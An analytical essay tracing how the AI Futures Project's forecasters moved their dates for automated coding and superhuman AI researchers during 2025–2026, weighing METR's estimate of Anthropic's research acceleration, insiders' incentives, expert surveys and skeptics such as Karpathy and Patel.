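The AI Futures Project is a small group of forecasters whose best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. Its members think superhuman AI could be catastrophic and want companies to slow down. They have published their probabilities several times since April 2025, which shows how their views changed during the slowdown debate. Their dates moved later until January 2026, then earlier, gradually at first and suddenly in November.

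### A scenario set in the most likely year

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story of how AI might progress through the end of 2027. To explain why the subject mattered, it opened by saying that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. That is doubtful for Google DeepMind's Hassabis, who had spoken of five to ten years at his London briefing a few weeks earlier. *AI 2027* based its own dates on sources including trends, war games, comments from experts and Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI.

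In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain fully automates coding at the start of 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. Many readers took this to mean the authors expected superintelligence in 2027. In November 2025, the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published, and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

The gap comes from a long tail of late dates. In August 2026, the co-author Eli Lifland forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. He gave it a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070.

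The way the authors wrote the story may also have made it too fast. They wrote one period, then asked what would follow, and repeated this until the end. Suppose a story has five steps, each with a 70% chance of happening on time and a 30% chance of taking an extra year. A writer who always chooses the likelier outcome will describe no delays, but the chance that all five steps happen on time is only 17%.

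### Later dates and a correction

Lifland's dates were later than the story's from the start. His median for a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2030. The group's model at the time gave December 2028, but he added time for anything it might have missed.

At the end of December 2025 the group published a new model, the AI Futures Model, which has three stages. AI first automates coding, then "research taste" (the judgment needed to choose research directions, design experiments and interpret results), and then improves itself very quickly. The group used METR's time horizons to estimate the date of the first stage. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder milestone was now late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. Lifland's median had moved about two years later since *AI 2027*, even though the new milestone was slightly easier to reach.

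In January 2026, press reports claimed that the authors had abandoned their forecast, and the group published a correction. The authors had moved their dates later, but comparing the story's 2027 with Kokotajlo's late 2029 makes the change look bigger than it was, because the first is a most likely year and the second is a median. A median of late 2029 also left a lot of probability on earlier years.

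### Grading the scenario

In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was happening at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 story. In the story, automated coding arrives 21 months after April 2025 and superintelligence arrives after 33 months. At 65% of that pace, they would take about 32 and 51 months, arriving in late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they adjusted the dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

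The 65% is an average of very different results. OpenAI's annual revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the authors had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace the authors had meant to predict, or 0.66 times the pace shown in their published graph, which contained an error. Averaging all the predictions directly, instead of grouping them by category first, gave 75%.

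The worst result was for how much AI speeds up AI research, which the story depends on most. The AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate for early 2025 so much that its new figure for the end of the year was about what it had originally assumed for the beginning. The story's sudden takeoff could not happen on time unless AI made research much faster.

Even so, the grades were poor evidence for a plateau, because the story describes extremely fast progress and two-thirds of that pace is still fast. With more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the pace to about 75% in July, and the group put it at 70 to 90% in August.

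### The April update

By April, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the main reason was that AI agents had improved at coding faster than the two had expected. After seeing METR's revised measurements and results for new models, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

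Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need. He had thought it would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he reduced this to one year. Cutting the requirement by two-thirds removes about 1.6 doublings, which take six months at his new doubling time and almost nine at his old one. So between a third and a half of the change in his forecast came from a judgment about what the measurements meant, which he could not have checked against METR's data.

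### The rule for insider claims

The April update also mentioned that some AI company researchers whom the forecasters respected expected automated AI research even sooner than the forecasters did, and were "doubling down, both in public and in private discussions". The AI Futures Project gave these claims some weight, but not much, because many other researchers expected this automation later.

A footnote gave the argument. If nobody at the AI companies thought an Automated Coder was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so some researchers' predictions of one by then must be at least slight evidence in its favor.

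The size of the effect depends on how often people would make such a claim if it were false. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a forecaster gives the Automated Coder a 40% chance of arriving by 2029. If it will arrive by then, there is a 98% chance that some respected insiders will predict it. If it won't, there is still an 80% chance, since large companies always employ some optimists.

| What the forecaster hears | Chance if it will arrive by 2029 | Chance if it won't | New probability |
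|---|---|---|---|
| Some insiders predict it | 98% | 80% | 45% |
| No insiders predict it | 2% | 20% | 6% |

Hearing the prediction raises the probability by only five percentage points, because the forecaster already expected to hear it. Not hearing it would lower the probability by 34 points. Private predictions might deserve more weight than public ones, because a researcher talking to a friend has less reason to promote the company. But people who sincerely believe in their work can be too optimistic in private as well.

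### The August uplift model

By August the group wanted a better basis for its forecasts than time horizons, because nobody knew how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. Lifland and colleagues now preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at an AI company. If uplift is 1x, AI gives no help, so the useful part is uplift minus one. Their simple model assumes that this part doubles at regular intervals:

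*months needed* = *d* × log<sub>2</sub>((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Here *u* is uplift now, *U* is the uplift of an Automated Coder, and *d* is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2x for *u*, 20x for *U* and five months for *d*. The useful part (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

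Anthropic's staff had reported much higher uplift and faster growth. Their survey answers rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the uplift above 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The surveys ended with an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. The table shows the effect of replacing Kokotajlo's figures with these.

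| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Months to 20x |
|---|---|---|
| 2x (Kokotajlo) | 5 months (Kokotajlo) | 21 |
| 4x (staff) | 5 months (Kokotajlo) | 13 |
| 2x (Kokotajlo) | 3.5 months (staff) | 15 |
| 4x (staff) | 3.5 months (staff) | 9 |
| 1.04x (lowest METR figure) | 5 months (Kokotajlo) | 44 |

Someone who believed the staff would therefore expect an Automated Coder around the end of May 2027, a year before Kokotajlo's date. Even that estimate is probably too late, because the 4x figure was from the spring and uplift had probably risen by August. The definition of an Automated Coder affects the forecast much less than the uplift estimate does. Raising the target from 20x to 32x, the figure in the group's full model, adds only three and a half months to Kokotajlo's forecast.

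People often misjudge their own productivity, and in May METR (2026) criticized the small sample and wording of a staff survey that Anthropic used in a risk report. However, a steady bias would affect the level of uplift more than its growth. If staff always report twice the real benefit, their estimate of *u* is too high but the doubling time is correct. Lifland and colleagues made a similar point, but Kokotajlo still used five months, partly out of respect for the views of Lifland and Greenblatt.

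METR (2026) itself considered the trial behind the lowest figure, 1.04x, unreliable, partly because cutting the programmers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have changed who took part.

METR also had indirect evidence that Kokotajlo's estimate was too low. In a July note, METR (2026) estimated how much Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer would raise a researcher's total output. If coding used to take half a researcher's time, one standard economic model gives an increase of the square root of eight, or about 2.8x. Every model METR tried gave more than 2x, without counting any help on other tasks. But the calculation assumes the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and Anthropic itself thought the eightfold figure exaggerated the real gain.

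Kokotajlo's overall median for the Automated Coder in August was November 2027, six months before the simple model's date. Lifland's was January 2030, and their colleague Brendan Halstead's was January 2029. All three forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible. Kokotajlo was encouraged that uplift, time horizons and company revenue all gave him similar dates. But the group admitted that its members might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed.

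### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

Three months later the forecasters had much better evidence. METR staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and looked at internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment for the work.

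Their main measure was an Anthropic index that combines scores from many tests, mostly ones with clear right answers. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reported that the index had been rising by about 15 points a year, then by about 29 a year from October 2025. METR estimated that growth was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends on the method of analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) noted that other reasonable methods gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. METR thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between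 March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

Mowshowitz pointed out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at the old rate. The unreleased models make that hard to believe, so METR's information about them gave it an advantage over other outsiders.

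METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began. It was confident that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change. Some of the interviews suggest how AI could have contributed. One researcher said that some ideas used to take a day or two just to code and run, and that he was willing to try more of them with AI's help. Others gave AI agents as many as ten ideas to test at once.

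Readers have to take much of this on trust because of Anthropic's redactions, which METR reported were meant to avoid helping other developers. The published scores support the 1.9 figure, but most of the evidence for the 80% is missing. Even people who saw the redacted material could interpret much of it in several ways, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

### From 1.9x to 1.7x

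On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's estimates that AI alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Simple arithmetic gives about the same number. If total progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. If AI was responsible for only half of the extra, the answer would be 1.45. At the bottom of METR's range, where total progress is 1.3 times as fast, an 80% share would give only about 1.24.

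A 1.7-fold acceleration in AI progress is much more impressive than engineers working 1.7 times as fast. Cotra (2026) explained why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, using a doubling of progress as an example. AI progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power for training. If AI speeds up only the improvement of algorithms, they have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. She estimated that they would have to improve two to three times as fast, allowing for uncertainty about METR's figures.

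Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, making labor four times as productive only doubles the rate of discovery. Cotra therefore squared her 2–3x speed-up in discovery to get a 4–9x speed-up in labor. She raised this to about 10x because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff were informally reporting about 12x.

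These figures allow a rough test of the August inputs. Kokotajlo's 2x, with a five-month doubling time, would have grown to about 2.4x by late October. The staff's 4x from the spring, with a 3.5-month doubling time, would have grown to 11x to 13x. If Cotra is right, the forecast based on insiders' reports was far more accurate. But her estimate depends on METR's, and at the lower end of METR's range the labor speed-up would be much smaller.

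### The new date

The acceleration surprised the forecasters. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November. By this measure, actual progress had moved from behind the AI 2027 scenario to five months ahead of it.

The November update reported that all its authors now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher, good enough to replace a company's human researchers, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

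| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026, Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026, Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026, Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026, Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

Lifland's forecast changed the most. A Superhuman AI Researcher must also be able to do all the coding, so his median date for the Automated Coder can now be no later than the end of 2027. That is at least two years earlier than his median less than three months before.

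The forecasters used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. The median date was February 2027 in the runs of their old model where AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. The date was later when they also required a factor of 1.2 in May 2026. Extending the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI had automated gave late 2027. Extending the speed-ups that staff reported gave the latest date, mid-2028.

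This agreement is limited evidence for the dates, because most of the methods use data from Anthropic. If Anthropic's index exaggerates progress, several of the dates are too early. The February 2027 date is also less reliable because it comes from runs that the forecasters had considered very unlikely, and a model that gave current conditions such a low probability may not predict the next few months well. Lifland and colleagues said that they had written the update quickly and might have made modeling errors, though they doubted that these would change the main conclusion. They had not worked out why the old model was wrong.

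### Did they react too late, or too much?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 was somewhat less than 50% likely, and worried that some people now treated superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. Small errors in estimating how quickly progress is accelerating can move the forecast date by a lot. He also thought most of the change in the forecast should have come months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying that AI was speeding up their work. Six weeks before METR's report, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

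Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

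The forecasters still had a good reason to give METR more weight than Anthropic. METR does not sell AI models, and its staff had not expected much acceleration, so they were less likely to report a doubling that had not happened. In the invented example, suppose METR had a 90% chance of reporting a doubling if the Automated Coder was going to arrive by 2029, and a 20% chance otherwise. Its report would then raise the probability of arrival by 2029 from 40% to 75%, while the insiders' predictions would raise it only to 45%.

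Mowshowitz's criticism is stronger when applied to the staff surveys. An insider's prediction of when AI will automate research is partly a guess about unsolved problems. The surveys, repeated over several months, measured uplift, though poorly, and had shown it growing much faster than Kokotajlo assumed in August. Kokotajlo was right to doubt the 4x figure, but he had less reason to doubt the growth rate.

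## How much weight company leaders' forecasts deserved

The AI Futures Project treated predictions from AI company researchers as only slight evidence that automated AI research was near, because large companies always employ some optimists. Company leaders' forecasts are harder to weigh, because leaders know more than outsiders but have more to gain from what people believe.

### What insiders know

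Company leaders see new models months before the public does. They also see internal test results and data on how staff use AI. This information can be very valuable for forecasting. When METR's staff saw some of it at Anthropic in 2026, their report moved Lifland's forecast by at least two years.

The advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer. An unreleased model shows what customers will have in a few months, but a forecast for two years away also depends on research that nobody has done yet. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, a podcast episode from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) pointed out that AI companies scale up one method until the returns diminish, then look for another. They had found a new one several times, but people inside the companies, like those outside, could only speculate about whether they would do so again.

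Amodei's colleagues saw the same models he did. If those models had clearly supported a date of early 2027, many of his colleagues should have predicted it too, but Greenblatt knew of only Clark. Amodei's date therefore probably depended more on how he interpreted the evidence than on the evidence itself. Some insiders were becoming less optimistic. A senior employee of an AI company told Wiblin that his timelines had lengthened in 2025 because training models to reason about mathematics and code had not made them much better at messier jobs such as booking a flight.

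Inside information should at least help leaders notice their mistakes early. Greenblatt, who gave Anthropic's date a 6% chance, argued in his Redwood Research post that if he was right, the company could probably see strong evidence of it by mid-2026, and perhaps as early as late 2025. A date that a leader reaffirms a few months before it arrives is thus better evidence than one named years ahead, but Amodei let his date slip.

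Leaders also decide what their companies spend, so their forecasts are partly plans. Money buys computing power and staff more reliably than new ideas, but spending can show whether leaders believe their own forecasts. *AI 2027, 6 Months Later* (2025), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, looked for companies that were using AI heavily to speed up their own research, as the AI 2027 scenario requires, and found only Anthropic. OpenAI had moved towards consumer products, such as its Sora app and shopping features. FutureSearch had a stake in the answer because it had predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected. The finding suggests that Anthropic's leaders believed their forecasts, but not that the forecasts were right. For OpenAI, the finding was soon out of date, as the company's own researchers relied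 heavily on AI by the autumn of 2026.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, drew a more skeptical conclusion from companies' spending on training AI in particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not close if they won't. He considered the reply that companies only need to train an AI researcher, which could then work out how to make AI learn properly. But an AI researcher does not need to know how to make a consultant's slides, so the companies' choices suggested to him that they expected models to remain poor learners.

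A simpler reply is that a company expecting AGI in 2028 still needs revenue from customers in 2026 to fund its development. Teaching a model to use Excel is worthwhile even if the skill becomes obsolete in two years, so paying for such training is weak evidence of what leaders believed.

### Fundraising and selection

The most common reason for distrusting leaders' forecasts is that the leaders use them to raise money. Goldman noted that OpenAI's promise of AGI helped it raise billions of dollars. A leader who needs investors has a reason to name an early date whether or not he believes it, so his forecast is weak evidence that AGI is near, though it may still be right.

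Mowshowitz applied the argument to Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code. He said he would have bet against it, but he could not see what Anthropic gained from such hype unless Amodei believed it. A six-month forecast is poor advertising if it is wrong, because investors will soon see it fail. That defense is weaker for a two-year forecast, because a company may raise money several times before the two years are up.

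Fundraising also explains only some of the differences between leaders. Hassabis, whose research Google can fund from its own profits, gave later dates than Amodei, who needed outside investors. But Sutskever also needed outside investors, and he gave a range of 5 to 20 years.

Selection is a harder problem because it can skew a company's forecasts without anyone exaggerating. Suppose 10% of AI researchers expect AGI within five years, and they are five times as likely as other researchers to join a company that is trying to build it. About 36% of that company's researchers will then expect AGI within five years, before any of them has seen an unreleased model. Founders are the extreme case. Legg was predicting human-level AI for the late 2020s before he co-founded DeepMind, so he can't have invented that forecast to promote the company or based it on inside information.

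By the summer of 2026, concern about the speed of AI progress had spread well beyond founders. Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the frontier*, a statement calling for an international effort to develop ways of managing that speed. The signatures show that many staff took very fast progress seriously, though a person can want ways to manage it without expecting AGI by any particular year.

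### Reasons to play AGI down

Leaders sometimes have reasons to make AGI sound distant or vague. Tegmark accused Altman of doing so to avoid regulation. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave the company another reason to be careful, and the contract seems to have affected research as well as speeches. Goldman cites a Wired report that people at OpenAI debated whether publishing a paper on how to measure AI progress could make it harder to declare AGI later.

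Alarming the public also has drawbacks for companies. Some critics think companies talk about extreme outcomes to make their work seem important and to distract from harms they are already causing. AAAI (2025), a report by a leading scientific society for AI researchers, describes this suspicion but says it is reasonable to question whether companies benefit from the idea that their technology will end humanity. Amodei's forecasts came with warnings about extreme outcomes and requests for government action. In August 2026, Anthropic's public estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research was lower than its private one, the opposite of what one would expect if the company were hyping its progress.

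Leaders had incentives to give both earlier and later dates, so nobody can correct their forecasts by adding a standard number of years. Past accuracy is a better guide, and in Todd's comparison most leaders had been only a little too optimistic.

### Skeptics who saw no plateau

Many people who doubted the leaders' dates did not think AI had stalled. The Second Thoughts blog essay *AI is Racing Forward*, for example, is subtitled "Progress Hasn't Stalled; But AGI Is Not Yet Near". It quotes Amodei as saying that the trend pointed to 2026 or 2027 but that "some mild delay" was most likely. He left that qualification out of many later statements.

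The best-known skeptic of this kind was Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left. In an interview that Patel published on 17 October 2025, Karpathy said AGI was still about a decade away. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had called 2025 the year of agents and that Karpathy preferred "decade of agents". Willison (2025) noted in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that by an agent Karpathy meant something like an employee or intern one might hire. Karpathy told Patel that existing agents were not intelligent enough, handled too few kinds of input and couldn't use a computer properly, Fortune (2025) reported.

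Karpathy's ten-year estimate came from intuition. He had watched people make predictions about AI for about 15 years, and he thought the remaining problems were solvable but difficult. "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me," he said in *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025). He also called the industry's agents "slop". Fortune reported that the head of one prediction-market company wrote that if this interview did not pop the AI bubble, nothing would. But Karpathy was predicting a decade of progress rather than a plateau.

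Two months later he tried newer coding agents, compared them to a powerful alien tool, and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin calls this a complete reversal, and for coding agents it was, but the passage Wiblin quotes is about programming and gives no new date for AGI.

Patel had made a more detailed case in June 2025. After spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, he concluded that their main weakness was that they did not improve with practice (Patel, 2025). He compared using one to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and leaving written notes for the next. Better notes would help a little, but no student would learn to play. He gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and a 50% chance of being able to learn any white-collar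 job as well as a person does by 2032.

Kokotajlo replied that he agreed about the taxes but expected human-like learning by the end of 2028. He thought AI that could do all the coding would speed up research enough to solve, within months, problems that seemed likely to last until 2032. Greenblatt had a median close to Patel's but disagreed about the obstacle. He thought people learn on the job by noticing what went well and adjusting, much as reinforcement learning adjusts a model. On this view, AI is worse than people at judging its own work and needs more examples, but both weaknesses were already shrinking. He expected AI to automate AI research before it could learn as efficiently as the best people.

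Patel also disagreed with insiders. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told him they expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026, able to gather someone's receipts, ask about unclear ones and file a tax return. With a few weeks left, that forecast looks too early, since GPT-6 Astra still fails more than a quarter of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0.

Marcus went further than Karpathy or Patel because he thought the industry's whole approach would fall short of AGI. A person can hold that view without believing that AI progress has stalled. A month after GPT-5 came out, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) disputed the claim of a stall in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*. A reader, Thane Ruthenis, replied that rapid progress was "indisputable" but that he was surer than ever that language models would not lead to AGI.

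Wiblin described a similar split in January 2026. The expected date of AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved back 28 months during 2025, from July 2031 to November 2033, and he gave two technical reasons for the change. First, more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models seemed to come from letting them think for longer, and the world did not have enough chips to keep increasing that time tenfold. Second, reinforcement learning was extremely inefficient, because a model might reason for hundreds of pages and learn only whether its final answer was right. He treated the claim that AI had stopped improving as a separate belief, common among journalists and academics, and called it "clearly completely misguided". 80,000 Hours concluded that AI progress had neither taken off nor stalled in 2025.

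### What researchers and forecasters expected

Surveys depend less on any one person's incentives. The most quoted is AAAI's, from March 2025. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. AAAI received 475 responses. About 67% of respondents were academics and 19% worked in companies, and around a fifth were students.

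Respondents chose which topics to answer, so the 76% may not represent all 475. Brooks writes in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter of the AAAI report, that only 36%, or about 170 people, answered the questions on hype. Of those, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matched reality. People who dislike hype were probably more likely to choose that topic.

The scaling question also gave no date and did not cover new methods. Hassabis had doubts about existing methods but still gave AGI an even chance by 2030, so a researcher could answer "unlikely" and agree with his forecast. The result is stronger evidence against Musk's forecast, because he had argued mainly from the growth of computing hardware. The result also predates GPT-5 by five months, so it cannot show that researchers saw a plateau in August.

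The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more useful survey, because it asked for dates and quantities. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds, which began in June 2025. The panel had 339 experts from universities, industry and policy groups, who spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their answers in writing. The institute also surveyed the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

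Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert expected much slower progress than company leaders, who they said predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. They asked panelists to predict how the panel would describe AI progress at the end of 2030. On average, the experts expected 23% of panelists to choose a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outcompetes any software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks, and 28% to choose a "slow" one, in which AI is still close to its 2025 level. The institute first presented these figures as probabilities and later corrected the wording. A predicted share of votes is a poor substitute for a probability, since a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think that candidate has a 90% chance of winning.

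The panel also provides a limited test of whether the AI industry selects for optimists. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, which suggests that working in the industry did not by itself make people much more optimistic. But only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and the results don't show how company founders differ from everyone else.

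*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a later round of forecasts made in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median date if that happens was 2050. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen moves the even-odds date to around 2057. Under the survey's strict definition, AI had to outperform 90% of professionals in every non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. This definition explains part of the difference from Legg's date for minimal AGI, but hardly any of the difference from Amodei's, because his powerful AI must outperform the most capable people in the world.

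Several of the panel's forecasts have already met with events.

| Question | Median expert | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3, by 2030 | 75% | 97.6% on Tier 4, which is harder |
| AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | 60% chance | AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 (asked in April and May 2026) | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |
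| Share of US work hours in which people use generative AI, 2030 | 18% | Not yet due |

These questions are mostly about mathematics and software, where AI improved fastest, so they may exaggerate how far the experts were wrong overall. But the experts' forecasts for METR's 80% horizon still look too cautious, because they imply an abrupt slowdown that METR's trend showed no sign of. The median expert expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the last eight months of 2026, doubling about every seven months, but gave even odds that it would reach eight hours by 2030. Getting from 3.4 to eight hours in three years would mean doubling only every two and a half years. Superforecasters, who had been slightly more cautious than the experts in 2025, expected eight hours by 2028.

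### What later results did to the slowdown claim

When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the month before GPT-5 came out, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI had revised the problems since the launch, but a revision could hardly explain such a large rise.

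A single mathematics test could be a special case, so broader measures matter more. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines about 40 tests from many fields. According to Wiblin, it rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times as fast from September 2024. Other analyses of the data show a smaller acceleration, but even the most pessimistic one shows AI advancing as fast in late 2025 as ever. GPT-5 was on the trend.

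Progress had not stalled in August 2025, and Newport's explanation for a plateau has also held up poorly. He argued that post-training would yield no more great leaps, but reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, contributed much to the coding agents that changed Karpathy's mind. The best explanation Wiblin knew of was that companies had put more data and computing power into existing methods. He called his January episode perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published, and by July he thought longer thinking time had mattered less than analysts believed.

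The agents also improved without any visible advance in continual learning. That weakens Patel's argument about what AI can do in software, where a model can read the whole project and test its own work. It does less to weaken his example of a video editor, who has to learn one employer's taste over six months.

The results of 2026 have not settled the separate question of whether AGI is near. According to a METR rule of thumb that Wiblin reports, an AI that succeeds at half the tasks of a given length always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes, so a company that wanted to replace its staff would still need people for those it never completes. AI agents also struggled when researchers had them run a real shop and café. Karpathy's ten-year timeline for AGI runs until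 2035, so it is too early to say he was wrong.

### Capabilities and effects

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend mostly on how quickly people and organizations change. They take seriously the idea that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this will end in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks a computer can check and on open-ended ones. Narayanan was also one of the expert panel's authors.

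Amodei also expected such a lag, but Mowshowitz thought Amodei's prediction about code was wrong more about how fast people would adopt AI than about what AI could do.

Patel had rejected this kind of explanation in his December 2025 essay. Companies hire people all the time, he argued, and a skilled immigrant can start work at once. An AI that matched a human worker should be even easier to take on, since it could read a company's files in minutes and its employer could copy it. If companies were not hiring AI on that scale, he concluded, the models must still lack important abilities. But companies already know how to manage people, pay them and hold them responsible, and they may have to work all of that out again for AI.

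Revenue gives some idea of how fast customers can adopt AI. Patel expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work. In July 2026 Wiblin reported that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on track for combined annualized revenue of more than $200 billion by the end of that year. That pace was about three years ahead of Patel's forecast, even though AI was still far from automating all knowledge work.
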